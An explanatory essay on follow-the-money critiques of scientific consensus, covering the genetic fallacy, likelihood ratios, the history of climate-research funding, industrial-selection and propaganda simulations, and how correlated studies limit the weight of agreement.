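# Did funding make the consensus? Follow-the-money critiques in climate science, tobacco, nutrition and AI risk

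## What it means to say that money made a scientific consensus

A scientific consensus is broad agreement among the researchers who study a question. People who reject a consensus often make a follow-the-money critique, arguing that scientists hold the conclusion because of who paid for the research rather than because of the evidence. Critics have made this argument about climate change, vaccines, genetically modified crops and nutrition, and more recently about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence.

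Rick Perry, then governor of Texas and a candidate for the Republican presidential nomination, gave a blunt version of the claim that money made a scientific consensus at a breakfast with business leaders in New Hampshire on August 17, 2011. According to CBS News' *Rick Perry suggests global warming is a hoax* (2011), he claimed that a substantial number of scientists had "manipulated data so that they will have dollars rolling into their projects." Mooney noted in *Washington Post Dings Rick Perry's Climate Denial* that the *Washington Post*'s fact checker repeatedly asked Perry's spokesmen for evidence and got none.

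Perry accused scientists of faking something. Many people who say "follow the money" are making milder charges, which are harder to check.

### Falsification, selection and silence

In the falsification version, researchers fake or alter results for pay, which does happen. In 2005 a professor who ran a genetics lab at the University of Wisconsin was urgently seeking grants to keep it running, after one researcher had already lost a job to a funding shortage. Six graduate students noticed that a grant document made the lab's earlier work look slightly better than it was, WSHU (2017) reported. They told the department chairman, though they expected that they could lose their projects or even their places in graduate school. The professor quit and later pleaded guilty to scientific misconduct, according to WGBH's *How a budget squeeze can lead to sloppy science and even cheating* (2017).

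The motive was the one Perry described. But the people who caught it were junior, worked inside the lab, liked their professor and had a lot to lose. For falsification to produce a whole consensus, it would have to happen in many labs with different staff, and nearly all their students and technicians would have to keep quiet. If this version is right, raw data will fail to match published papers, independent replications (repeats by teams that share no staff, data or funder with the original team) will fail, and insiders or documents will eventually reveal the falsification.

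Selection by funding can produce a consensus without anyone lying. Funders support some honest researchers, methods and topics while the others decline, and after a decade or two the field consists of the people who got the money. An audit of the data would find nothing wrong. If selection produced the consensus, we would expect that studies disagree according to who paid for them, that methods nobody wanted to fund would have given a different answer, and that opinion in the field shifts some years after the money does, since funding affects opinion largely through training and hiring.

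The silence version of the claim is that scientists dare not disagree because funding agencies would then turn them down. The Conversation's *What do sugar and climate change have in common?* describes this as a favourite reply of climate sceptics. If it is true, scientists' private opinions should differ from their public ones. Anonymous surveys should show more doubt than signed papers, and dissent should be more common among scientists who are retired, get their money elsewhere or live under another government.

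Power over budgets can make scientists careful about what they say. In June 2026 almost 1,000 US members of scientific societies in ecology, evolution and marine science answered a survey on federal policy, and the American Society of Naturalists' *A technical report on the impacts of federal policies* (2026) records restrictions and chilling effects on speech and travel for the second year running. The societies had sent the survey to tens of thousands of people, and those with a complaint were probably more likely to answer, so it can't reliably show how common the problem is. It does show something about the direction of the pressure, since fear pushes people toward whatever the current funder wants. Anyone who argues that a consensus formed because scientists were afraid to disagree therefore has to name a funder who wanted that conclusion at the time.

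A critic who first alleges falsification, then alleges selection when the data turn out to be sound, is making a different claim and needs new evidence for it.

### Why the source of the money does not settle the question

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a study shows that voters demand it. The position may be right even though her motive is poor. Even a plainly unreliable process can produce true beliefs. A magic eight-ball, the toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right about half the time. To infer from a belief's origin that it is *false*, one would have to show that the process behind it produces errors more often than truths. Paid research rarely fits that description, because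 funders pay for conclusions that suit them, and some of those are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of factory owners who produce studies showing that their pollution is within legal limits. Such studies may be sound even though they are self-serving.

Klement also argues that someone who says "nearly all the experts believe this, and the best explanation is that they have found out the truth" is already reasoning from the origin of a belief, so a critic can fairly offer a different origin. If money explains the agreement better than the evidence does, the argument from agreement fails. The conclusion may still be true, and any direct evidence for it is unaffected.

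"Consensus" has two meanings in public argument. Hawks's *Consilience, convergence, and consensus* discusses an editorial by Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, who complained that the public takes the word to mean the result of an opinion poll, while scientists mean a process in which evidence converges. Critics can discredit a poll fairly easily by pointing to funding, but to discredit converging evidence they have to explain how funding led separate lines of work to the same result.

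Readers also have a legitimate everyday reason to ask who paid for research. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* separates arguments, which a reader can check whoever makes them, from testimony, where the speaker's honesty matters. A research paper is partly testimony, because the reader trusts that the authors made the measurements they describe and did not leave out the inconvenient ones. A conflict of interest, meaning a financial or other stake that could influence a researcher's judgement, is a reason to trust the paper less.

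Researchers dispute how much industry funding should lower a study's credibility. Conrad and Becker proposed ten criteria for judging the credibility of chemical safety studies and deliberately left out industry funding, calling criteria based on it unscientific. Sutton, Woodruff and colleagues (2011), in *Conrad and Becker's "10 Criteria" Fall Short of Addressing Conflicts of Interest*, replied that clinical research had already found a robust association between funders with a stake in the result and biased outcomes. They wanted reviewers to keep industry studies but count funding as one possible source of bias, and they acknowledged that the same evidence was still lacking for laboratory and animal research.

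That seems about right. Sutton and colleagues relied on evidence of a funding effect, a measured tendency of studies to reach conclusions that suit whoever paid for them. The term grew out of comparisons of drug studies in the mid-1980s, according to Krimsky's *Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Bias Research?* (2012). But Krimsky, a scholar of conflicts of interest, cautions in *Study finds conflicts of interest pollute science* that the effect shows up across a population of studies and does not determine the result of any single one. A reader who knows the funder can judge how suspicious to be before opening the paper, but the methods section may well change that judgment.

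Most people do not discount so carefully. On a London School of Economics blog, the psychologist Ralph Barnes and colleagues reported that accusing a scientist of a financial conflict of interest reduced public trust in a finding as much as criticising the evidence for it. The accusation takes one sentence to make, and it reduces trust whether or not it is true.

### What counts as a test

A test of the charge is an observation that is more probable if the consensus is sound than if money made it. "Sound" means here that researchers agree because the evidence led them to. "Money made it" means that they would have agreed whatever the evidence was. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one over the other:

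$$LR = \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{the consensus is sound})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{money made it})}$$

The vertical bar reads "given that". To update a belief, one multiplies the odds one started with by this ratio.

Suppose a company that stands to lose from a consensus pays for a large study of the question, and the study confirms the consensus. Say the chance of this was 80% if the consensus is sound (studies sometimes miss real effects, and companies sometimes bury results) and 20% if money made it. The result is then four times as likely if the consensus is sound, a ratio of 80/20. A reader who began at even odds should now put the odds that it is sound at 4 to 1, or 80%. A sceptic who began at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, should move to 4 to 9, or about 31%. Both have moved towards the consensus, though they still disagree. If the study had contradicted the consensus,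 the ratio would have been 20/80, and the even-odds reader would have dropped to 20%.

The numbers are invented, and in real cases people will argue about them. Writing them down still makes a lot of bad evidence easier to spot. It is almost certain under either hypothesis that scientists in the field live on grants, so that fact has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and shouldn't change anyone's mind. The same is true of a survey showing that nearly all the experts agree, since both sides are trying to explain that agreement.

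The denominator also depends on how money is supposed to have made the consensus. If government-funded scientists are faking data or hiding their doubts, a hostile company's study should expose them, and 20% is reasonable. If funding instead selects which scientists and methods succeed, the company's scientists may have trained in the same departments and learned the same flawed methods. The chance that they repeat the mistake might then be 50%, which cuts the ratio from 4 to 1.6. For similar reasons, when two confirming studies share data or methods, their combined ratio is less than the product of their separate ratios. The comparison also omits a third explanation, that researchers agree because they all made the same honest error.

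### Topics, conclusions and the funder's degree of control

Money nearly always changes what scientists study, and follow-the-money critiques often present evidence of this as if it proved that money also changes what scientists conclude. If a government triples its budget for research on a hazard, scientists will publish more papers about it, but they could still conclude that the hazard is small.

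The Conversation gives an example of a payment for a predetermined conclusion. In the 1960s, the sugar industry paid Harvard scientists for a literature review that would blame heart disease on fat and not sugar. Such payments are harder to distinguish from ordinary research funding when the funding is one-sided. If funders pay to look for a product's harms and nobody pays to look for its benefits, honest papers can add up to a misleading picture.

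A funder can control a study at several stages. *Strengthening the reporting of observational studies in epidemiology using mendelian randomisation (STROBE-MR)*, a set of guidelines for reporting a type of genetic study, tells authors to disclose the funder's role in developing the question, selecting the investigators, collecting and analysing the data, reviewing the results, and preparing or approving the manuscript. The more of these stages a funder controls, the more easily it can influence the conclusion as well as the topic.

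Government grants have traditionally given the funder little control once the topic is chosen. 4gravitons' *Government Science Funding Isn't a Precision Tool*, a post on a physics blog, explains why. Committees of scientists pick the projects, often knowing only part of the subject they are judging. Researchers change direction midway, and agencies lack the staff to police them. The money doesn't make scientists rich either, because when a grant covers part of a professor's salary, the university pays that much less. The grant pays for time, equipment and students, which gives scientists a strong reason to work on fashionable topics but only a weak reason to reach a particular answer.

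That description depends on rules that governments can change. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed giving political appointees the final say on US research grants (Vergano, 2026, *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say*). The proposal would also let agencies end active grants at any time if their priorities changed (van Deelen, 2026, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*). An official who can cancel a project halfway through has some influence over its findings. The National Science Foundation, a major funder of US basic research, backed away from adopting the plan in November. Congress has barred the budget office from finalising the rule until December 11, 2026. But AIBS, a biologists' association that opposes the rule, warns in *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* that other agencies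 are writing parts of it into their own policies.

A company contract can give the funder much more influence. The company can choose a researcher whose views it likes, stay in touch throughout the research, and have its publicity staff promote a result that suits it. The contract may also restrict what the researcher can disclose. The Embassy of Good Science's *Funding (Sponsorship) bias* cites a haematologist who faced a lawsuit for breach of contract after reporting concerns about the safety of a drug she was evaluating.

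Philanthropic grants fall somewhere in between and vary widely. A foundation seldom has a product to sell, and it often leaves the data and the decision to publish with the researcher. But a few staff members may choose the grantees without an outside panel, and in a small field one donor may pay for a large share of the work. That gives a foundation considerable power to choose who does the research, even if it never comments on a draft.

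### The statistics

Much of the evidence on these questions consists of ratios comparing two groups. Suppose 30 of 1,000 people exposed to a chemical fall ill, compared with 10 of 1,000 unexposed people. The **relative risk** is 3% divided by 1%, or 3. A value of 1 would mean the two groups had the same risk.

The **odds ratio** instead compares the odds of illness, 30 ill to 970 well against 10 ill to 990 well, which gives about 3.1. The two measures are nearly equal for rare outcomes but can differ widely for common ones. If 600 of the 1,000 exposed people and 200 of the 1,000 unexposed people fell ill, the relative risk would still be 3 but the odds ratio would be 6, so an odds ratio of 6 does not mean "six times as likely". Researchers use odds ratios because they cannot measure risk directly in studies that start with sick and healthy people and look back at their exposures.

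A **hazard ratio** compares the rates at which two groups experience an event, such as falling ill, among people who have not yet had it. A hazard ratio of 1.5 means that, at any given moment, the exposed group is falling ill at a rate 50% higher than the unexposed group. The measure suits studies that follow people for different lengths of time.

A **confidence interval** shows how much chance could have shifted the estimate. In the example, the 95% interval around the relative risk of 3 runs from about 1.5 to 6.1. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of them would contain the true value. With ten times as many people and the same proportions ill, the interval would shrink to between 2.4 and 3.8. When an interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference. The calculation allows only for chance, so a biased study with a million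 participants will produce a very narrow interval around the wrong number.

**Confounding** is a false appearance of cause that arises because a third factor is linked to both things being compared. In a hypothetical population, 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers develop a disease, and coffee has no effect on it. If half of coffee drinkers smoke but only a tenth of other people do, 5.5% of coffee drinkers will get the disease against 1.9% of the rest, a relative risk of about 2.9 even though coffee is harmless. The difference disappears when smokers are compared only with smokers. Comparisons of studies by funder can go wrong in the same way. If companies mostly pay for trials of drugs that already look promising, their trials will succeed more often even when everyone involved is honest.

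## The climate case: budgets, careers and the order of events

The strongest form of the charge against climate scientists does not assume that anyone lied, unlike the weakest, Rick Perry's claim that they fake their data. It starts from a warning that had nothing to do with climate. Three days before leaving office, Eisenhower (1961), in *Transcript of President Dwight D. Eisenhowers Farewell Address*, said that research had become so expensive that a government contract was now "virtually a substitute for intellectual curiosity." He feared that federal jobs and project money could come to dominate the nation's scholars, and also that public policy could become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite."

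One danger is that funders steer scientists, and another is that scientists steer the government, including its budgets. A growing climate budget could result from either, so it matters a lot whether the money or the conclusion came first.

### The charge without liars

In *Climate Science* (2008), Lindzen, an atmospheric physicist at MIT, argued that changes in how scientists understood their federal funding had weakened their incentive to solve problems. For about twenty years after the Second World War, he wrote, American scientists thought the public supported them out of gratitude for things like radar and penicillin, and that they could earn more gratitude by solving more problems. By the end of the 1960s they had come to believe that support depended on fear, of the Soviet Union or of cancer, which gave them little reason to solve the problems people feared. He added that universities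 want large programmes that never end, because they take a share of each grant (the "overhead") to pay their administrators.

Lindzen thought climate science was especially exposed because it was small and weak, people could easily connect it with natural disasters, and a handful of council members could speak for a scientific society with thousands of members. He called this system vulnerable to corruption rather than corrupt in itself. But in the same paper he also accused scientists of adjusting data and theory to suit politics, which is a charge of falsification.

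*Is the Government Buying Science or Support?* (Wojick and Michaels 2015), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, lists fifteen points at which federal money could bias research. These range from how Congress sets up a programme, through the choice of referees and the assumptions in computer models, to press releases and news stories. Small biases could add up in what Wojick and Michaels call a cascade, in which one slanted budget leads to many slanted calls for proposals, each call to several projects, and each project to several papers and headlines. They say they make "no specific allegations" and want others to measure any bias.

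One proposed measurement compares funding for research on the carbon cycle with funding for research on the sun's influence on climate. Heavy spending on carbon might show that the government had picked its favourite hypothesis, or that carbon dioxide matters more and sensible funders spent more on it for that reason. The ratio can't separate these explanations. Research on the sun did receive some funding. Satellites have measured the sun's output since the late 1970s and have found no rise large enough to explain the warming.

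In *Causes and Consequences of the Climate Science Boom*, Butos and McQuade apply the economic theory of "Big Players" to climate science. A Big Player is an actor, such as a central bank, whose decisions move everyone else in a market but who does not face the market's discipline. Traders stop studying the fundamentals and instead guess what the Big Player will do, or copy one another. Butos and McQuade argue that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, has a similar effect on scientists. In their account, the IPCC declares one hypothesis settled, governments pay for research that assumes it, and young scientists follow because that is the safe choice.

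The safety argument is easy to put in symbols. Suppose a dissenter's reputation gains $G$ if the dissent proves right and loses $L$ if it proves wrong, while a follower's reputation stays where it is in both cases. If $p$ is the chance that the dissenter is right, dissent pays only when

$$pG > (1-p)L, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

If a scientist loses three times as much by being wrong alone as they gain by being right alone, they should dissent only when at least 75% sure. With good evidence, someone who has found a real flaw can be that sure. Butos and McQuade think that the IPCC has made the available evidence so unreliable that hardly anyone can reach that level of confidence, and that the herd therefore keeps growing.

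They accept the greenhouse effect and the human contribution to rising carbon dioxide, and mainly dispute climate sensitivity, the warming that would follow from a doubling of carbon dioxide. They also grant that generous funding, even funding that favours one hypothesis, does no harm until it weakens the usual process of criticism, and they call the stories of scientific misbehaviour "anecdotal." Their theory therefore depends on the claim that the evidence is unreliable. The agreement among climate scientists, which they describe as a predictable result of herding, is just as predictable if the evidence is good.

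### Where the money went

The most quoted number in this argument comes from *Climate Money*, a 2009 report by Joanne Nova, a critic of mainstream climate science, for the Science and Public Policy Institute. The report put US federal spending on climate since 1989 at about $79 billion, including technology, foreign aid and tax breaks as well as science. A tax break for a wind farm may create a company that lobbies for climate policy, but it doesn't fund research into how much the planet will warm.

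These other categories can be very large. Butos and McQuade report that spending on federal climate programmes from 2001 to 2013 was $110.9 billion, or $145.3 billion with tax breaks, which made up almost a quarter of the larger total. Yearly spending on clean-energy technology rose from $1.7 billion to $5.8 billion over the same period.

Money could most plausibly buy a conclusion through the research budget, but much of that budget went to satellites. The US Global Change Research Program, which coordinates federal agencies' climate research, passed $1 billion a year in 1991 and reached $1.8 billion in 1995. In *Government*, a history of how Washington dealt with climate science, Weart (2018) notes that a good part of this was existing funding under new labels. More than half of the programme's funds went to a set of NASA satellites that had many purposes besides studying global change.

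Figures for the end of the decade are similar. *The Practice of Climate Change Scientists in the UK and US* (Matthews, 2004) puts the US total at about $1.6 billion a year. One of its tables, which counts only the science part of NASA's spending, gives $745 million for 1999. The National Science Foundation, the main funder of basic climate research, supplied $182 million of that $745 million, or a little over a tenth of the $1.6 billion total.

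Butos and McQuade think the official programme leaves too much out. They added other agencies' work, removed what seemed irrelevant, and arrived at $9.3 billion for climate research in the 2013 budget request, compared with just under $2.5 billion for the official programme in 2011. They admit such estimates are rough. The gap comes mostly from disagreement about what counts as climate science, so anyone who quotes a total should say which definition they used.

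Spending on satellites is a poor way to secure a conclusion, since people who doubt the conclusion can use the readings too. John Christy and NASA's Roy Spencer used satellite data to question how serious global warming was. So the $79 billion figure greatly overstates the financial incentive that climate scientists faced. Still, a few hundred million dollars a year in research grants is plenty to determine who gets to stay in a small field.

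### What a grant is worth to the person who wins it

A British academic with a permanent post usually earns the same salary with or without a grant. American universities often pay professors for nine months of the year, and a grant can cover the summer. One American sceptic told Matthews that this came to roughly 18% to 25% of a salary (two-elevenths to three-twelfths), and that sceptics needed it as much as anyone. Summer money is extra pay, unlike a grant that replaces part of the normal salary. But it is limited to a few months' wages, and a professor could earn the same amount by studying something other than climate, such as earthquakes.

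A scientist willing to sell a conclusion could have earned more from industry than from mainstream climate research. Matthews cites a 1999 report that prominent sceptics asked the fossil fuel industry for around $2,500 a day. People who can model fluids on a supercomputer can also usually earn more at a bank or an oil company than at a university. One sceptic alleged that several leading mainstream scientists had each collected about a million dollars for "being politically correct," but the claim remains unproven.

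This is decent evidence against fraud, since faking data would mean risking a career for a summer's wages. It is hardly any evidence against selection by funding, which does not depend on greed. A researcher who can't win grants can't hire students or buy computer time, and eventually does something else. The pressure is heaviest early in a career. British researchers without permanent posts had to write their own salaries into their grant applications, and Matthews found that the younger scientists felt the most vulnerable. A field could lose all its young dissenters this way even if its professors were honest and none of them got rich.

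### What scientists told an interviewer, and how panels choose

Matthews interviewed mainstream and sceptical climate scientists in both countries in 2000. All of them felt pressure to bring in money and agreed that it helps to write well-funded themes into a proposal. A British sceptic recalled a scientist who worked on sea temperatures and privately thought the expected change unimportant, but took global-warming money "because that's where the money is." The interviewees denied that any of this had affected their results, but this is weak evidence because they would probably have denied it in any case. Their admission about proposals is stronger evidence because it was unflattering, and it shows that scientists change how they describe their topics to get money.

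Scientists disagreed about whether funders punished dissent. Some American sceptics said that the National Science Foundation and the Environmental Protection Agency had turned them down for funding because of their views, and blamed the Clinton administration. One quoted a colleague who agreed with the sceptics but would never say so publicly, for fear that the Foundation would cut off the money. But another sceptic, at a prestigious university, had won government grants throughout a long career and thought that agencies were willing to fund healthy debate. A mainstream American scientist believed that the surest way to get more funding was to say that climate change wasn't happening.

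Some of the accusations contradict each other. One sceptic complained that the IPCC's 1995 report had waffled about uncertainty, which others saw as a bid for more research money. Another complained that the same report had overstated human influence on the atmosphere, also to get more research money. If both kinds of wording count as proof of greed, a report's wording can't be used to test for it.

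Grant-making does leave room for selection, mostly when budgets and priorities are set. In the system Matthews describes, the government and a research council first set the budget and its broad purpose. The council then consults scientists about themes and invites proposals. Outside experts referee each proposal, and a committee makes the final choice, usually from far more good projects than it can fund. Britain's Natural Environment Research Council devoted 77% of its budget to such themes and strategic priorities in 1999–2000. Politicians can therefore direct money towards climate research fairly easily, but they have much less say over which climate proposals win, because other scientists rank them.

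Those scientists may give lower scores to applicants who disagree with them. As Wojick and Michaels point out, outsiders can't easily check this because agencies seldom release rejected proposals or the referees' comments. Comparing winning and losing proposals, grouped by what the applicants had previously published about climate, would provide better evidence than interviews.

### Which came first

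If climate budgets created the belief that carbon dioxide warms the planet substantially, the budgets should have come before the belief. The dates are easier to check than the motives.

| Year | Work on carbon dioxide and climate | US money for research on climate change |
|---|---|---|
| 1896 | Svante Arrhenius, a Swedish chemist: doubling warms the planet by about 5–6°C | None |
| 1938 | Guy Callendar, a British engineer: about 2°C | None to speak of |
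| 1956 | Gilbert Plass, a physicist: about 3.6°C | No dedicated budget |
| 1958 | Charles Keeling begins continuous measurements of carbon dioxide | Temporary support from an international research programme |
| 1967 | Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, with an early computer model: about 2.3°C | A few per cent of roughly $50 million a year for all meteorology |
| 1979 | National Academy of Sciences panel under Jule Charney: 1.5–4.5°C | Under $20 million a year in 1974, then some increases |
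| 1990 | First IPCC report: 1.5–4.5°C | Under $50 million a year in the 1980s, by one estimate |
| 1991 | | Over $1 billion a year, satellites included |

The last jump looks bigger than it was because the billion included satellites and relabelled programmes, while the 1980s estimate covered only research aimed directly at global warming. This difference doesn't change the order of events.

Callendar did his climate work in his spare time. The Navy funded Plass to study how infrared rays pass through the air, which mattered for heat-seeking missiles, and he wrote up his greenhouse results in the evenings while working on weapons problems at Lockheed. The military, Weart remarks, had bought "an answer to a question it had never thought to ask." Keeling's measurements began as a minor item in a geophysics programme, and by 1963 their funding was under threat. Weart thinks much of this research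 would have gone far more slowly or not happened at all without Cold War budgets, but the officers who approved the funding had no stake in how much carbon dioxide warmed the planet.

Some people did find the result useful. In 1957 the physicist Edward Teller, who was promoting nuclear reactors, warned that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might melt the ice caps, but others had already worked out the idea.

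The Charney panel also began with outsiders. In 1979 the JASONs, physicists who usually advised the military, built a simple climate model and concluded that warming could be serious. This worried the president's science adviser, who asked the National Academy for a second opinion. Climate budgets stopped growing the following year. After 1981 the Reagan administration tried to cut carbon dioxide research in particular, and the Energy Department withdrew money it had promised the NASA scientist James Hansen, who had to lay off five people. The large budgets came only after the hot, dry summer of 1988 had made global warming a public issue. The first Bush administration, which resisted limits on emissions, funded this research partly as a substitute for action. Butos and McQuade themselves date the boom from the early 1990s.

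Scientists had lobbied for the money all along. Weart jokes that report after report concluded that "More Money Should Be Spent on Research." Even a 1983 Academy report that was largely reassuring about warming made more monitoring and research its main recommendation. This lobbying gives some support to Eisenhower's worry about scientists steering policy, but it doesn't suggest that they had to exaggerate to get funded.

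So dedicated climate money cannot have produced the theory, or the range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, because both existed first, but it could have affected what came later. In the 1970s some scientists doubted that the world was warming, and a few thought an ice age might be near. The agreement that humans have already warmed the planet formed mostly in the years of large budgets, as did most of the research on how much damage warming will do. The order of events is little evidence of whether those conclusions are biased.

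If money had been pushing estimates of climate sensitivity up, they should have climbed as budgets grew. Butos and McQuade, writing after more than twenty years of billion-dollar budgets, gave the IPCC's likely range as 1.5–4.5°C, the same as the Charney panel's. In 2021 the IPCC narrowed the range to 2.5–4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. The lower end rose, as a critic would have predicted, but the upper end fell, and the best estimate was the midpoint of the old range.

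A sceptic could answer that the estimate stayed the same because nobody wanted to contradict a famous report, which would be a kind of herding. Lindzen treats slow progress as a symptom of bad incentives, but concedes in a footnote that progress sometimes slows because a problem is hard or because the existing results are correct. A range that stays the same for decades fits all of these explanations, but it fits badly with the idea that growing budgets kept inflating the estimate.

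Butos and McQuade also pointed to about fifteen years without significant warming as a sign that the models were failing and the boom might be in trouble. But the ten years from 2015 to 2024 were the ten warmest on record. Government scientists keep most of those records, so a determined critic will want evidence from people with other incentives, such as Exxon's own forecasters, the sceptic who started the Berkeley Earth temperature project, or the team the US Energy Department chose to write its 2025 climate report.

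## Models of how funding can shift a field without dishonesty

Lindzen, Butos and McQuade all described ways grants could bias climate science without anyone lying. They argued without mathematical models, so it is hard to tell whether these biases would be large enough to matter. Philosophers of science have built simulations to find out, and simple arithmetic shows the basic idea.

Suppose laboratories test a chemical on rats in two ways. Half follow the rats for two years and find harm in 80% of their studies. The other half stop after three months and find harm in 40%. The manufacturer likes the short studies and pays for more of them, so the number of laboratories using the short method doubles in each of three rounds of grants, while the number using the long method stays the same.

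| Round | Laboratories using the long method | Studies that find harm |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 33% | 53% |
| 2 | 20% | 48% |
| 3 | 11% | 44% |

Most studies found harm at the start, but by the end most do not, although nobody lied or changed their mind. Sorting the studies by length would show that the rate of finding harm has not changed within either group. Long studies still find it 80% of the time and short ones 40%.

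The arithmetic doesn't show which method is better. If the long studies wrongly count the ordinary diseases of old rats as poisoning, the manufacturer's money has made the literature more accurate. Funders other than companies can shift the figure too. A charity that paid only for the long studies would push it towards 80%.

### Industrial selection

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, call this process industrial selection and describe a deadly example from heart medicine. An irregular heartbeat comes before most heart attacks, so some cardiologists in the 1970s expected drugs that steadied the heartbeat to prevent attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could also make the irregularity worse. His group tested the drugs by counting deaths, which takes years, while two other researchers, Morganroth and Winkle, counted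 irregular heartbeats, which takes days or weeks.

Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth, whose views did not change after he took the money, published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. By the mid-1980s even researchers without company funding were using the quick method. In 1989 a large randomised trial that counted deaths found that patients were more likely to die if they took the drugs. By one estimate the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

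Money may have influenced these researchers without their noticing, so Holman and Bruner simulated scientists whom it cannot influence. The 20 simulated scientists compare a drug with no treatment. Patients do well 50% of the time without the drug and 45% of the time with it, so the right conclusion is not to use it.

1. Each scientist has a method that makes each option look somewhat better or worse than it is. A normal distribution supplies these errors, and its variance measures how much methods differ across the field.
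2. In each round, scientists try whichever option they think is better on 50 to 100 patients. They then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.
3. A company funds every scientist whose method makes the drug look more than three percentage points better than it is. The money pays for 20 extra patients per round in one version and 100 in another.
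4. In each round there is a 2% chance that one scientist leaves. A newcomer takes the place and learns a method from someone in the field, most probably from someone who treats many patients.

Much of the effect comes from the last step, in which scientists train newcomers. Without funding, an average scientist treats 75 patients and has a 5% chance of training the next newcomer. If the company pays for 100 more patients for that scientist alone, the chance rises to about 11%.

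The simulated field reached the right answer less often when the company was paying, and less often still when it paid more. When all the scientists used the same method, the money had no effect, because the company had no reason to prefer one scientist to another. But large differences in method led the field to the wrong answer fairly often even without a company, so a wrong consensus in this model does not by itself show that a funder caused it.

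Holman and Bruner then added to their model a public agency that funds any scientist who treats more than 75 patients per round. This made things worse, because a scientist who could manage only 60 patients alone would reach 80 with the company's help and then get the public grant as well. The agency improved matters only when it ignored company-funded work.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, doubt that a real agency could do this, since scientists' disclosures of company money are unreliable. They also object that the company in the 2017 model knows from the start how favourable each scientist's method is. In their version, the company has to learn this from published results but can still reverse the consensus. Adding a funder that picks scientists at random largely counteracts the effect, presumably because random selection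 doesn't favour scientists whose output the company has already boosted.

A more serious gap in the 2017 model is that its scientists never find out that a method is bad. In the real case they did, and many of the company-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the drugs. How long a field stays wrong therefore depends partly on whether anyone will pay for a slow, expensive trial like that one.

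### Selective sharing

A company can also influence the scientists' audience without interfering with the scientists. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) simulated the tobacco industry's strategy of publicising independent studies that happened to suit it, which it used alongside its research grants.

In their model, a new treatment is slightly better than the old one, working perhaps 55% of the time instead of 50%. Scientists test it and share their results. Policy makers start out doubtful and hear from some of the scientists. They also hear from a propagandist, who looks through all the studies and, without faking any, passes on only those in which the new treatment did badly. In many runs, the scientists became more than 99% sure that the new treatment was better, while the policy makers became nearly certain that it wasn't.

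The propagandist relies on small studies that mislead by chance. If each study has ten patients, the better treatment will succeed in fewer than half the patients in about 26% of studies. That falls to about 13% with 100 patients per study and less than 0.1% with 1,000. Twenty laboratories running ten-patient studies therefore give the propagandist about five misleading results per round, and forty give about ten. If policy makers listen to a fixed number of scientists, a larger field can leave them worse informed.

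On average, a policy maker's confidence in the truth, $B$, changes from one round to the next according to

$$B_{t+1} = Y_S \times Y_P \times B_t,$$

where $Y_S$ is the effect of hearing from scientists, which is always above 1, and $Y_P$ is the effect of hearing from the propagandist, which is always below 1. When the product is below 1, every further round of scientific debate moves the public away from the truth. Philosophers had argued that slow debate is good for scientists because it stops them from settling on an answer too early. In these conditions it is bad for everyone else.

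A propagandist who pays for new studies does best by making them as small as possible. With enough money for 1,000 patients, a propagandist could run 1,000 single-patient studies and publish only the 450 or so in which the treatment failed. But Weatherall and colleagues found that sharing other people's results often works better, especially in a large field with a hard problem. It is also cheaper, and the studies do not carry a company's name. In the simulations, even a well-meaning journalist who reported one study from each side in every round slowed the public's movement towards the truth, but did not stop it.

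The policy makers in this model are rational only in a limited sense, because they apply Bayes' rule correctly but treat the propagandist's studies as if nobody had selected them. Someone who knew about the selection could discount those studies, and Weatherall and colleagues suggest investigating this as a defence.

Selective sharing supports the follow-the-money critique less than industrial selection does, because it explains how the public can doubt something that scientists agree on but not why the scientists agree.

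Accurate research can mislead people even when its results aren't flukes. O'Connor and Freeborn (2025), in *Industrial Distraction*, discuss Coca-Cola's funding of research on exercise and weight. Exercise does affect health, and the studies may be good. But someone who learns that inactivity causes obesity may reasonably blame sugary drinks less. In the same way, someone who is sneezing should think a cold less likely after learning that the pollen count is high, because the pollen already explains the sneezing. As *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out, companies often use this kind of research to shift blame from a product's design to its users.

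### How many witnesses is a consensus worth?

Fifty studies that agree count as fifty independent pieces of evidence only if their errors are unrelated. Studies that share a funder, data or methods tend to err in the same direction.

Suppose each of $n$ studies has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two studies have correlation $r$. The variance of their average is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)r\right].$$

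An average of $m$ fully independent studies would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of witnesses:

$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

Kish introduced the correction in the denominator to survey statistics in 1965, as *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) notes. With $r = 0.2$, fifty studies count as 50/10.8, or about 4.6, and five hundred count as 4.96. However large $n$ becomes, the effective number never passes $1/r$, which here is 5. A correlation of 0.2 means that all the studies share a fifth of their error variance, and averaging removes only the rest. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same limit for panels of AI models that grade answers. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found the ceilings "remarkably low" in a more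 general version of the problem.

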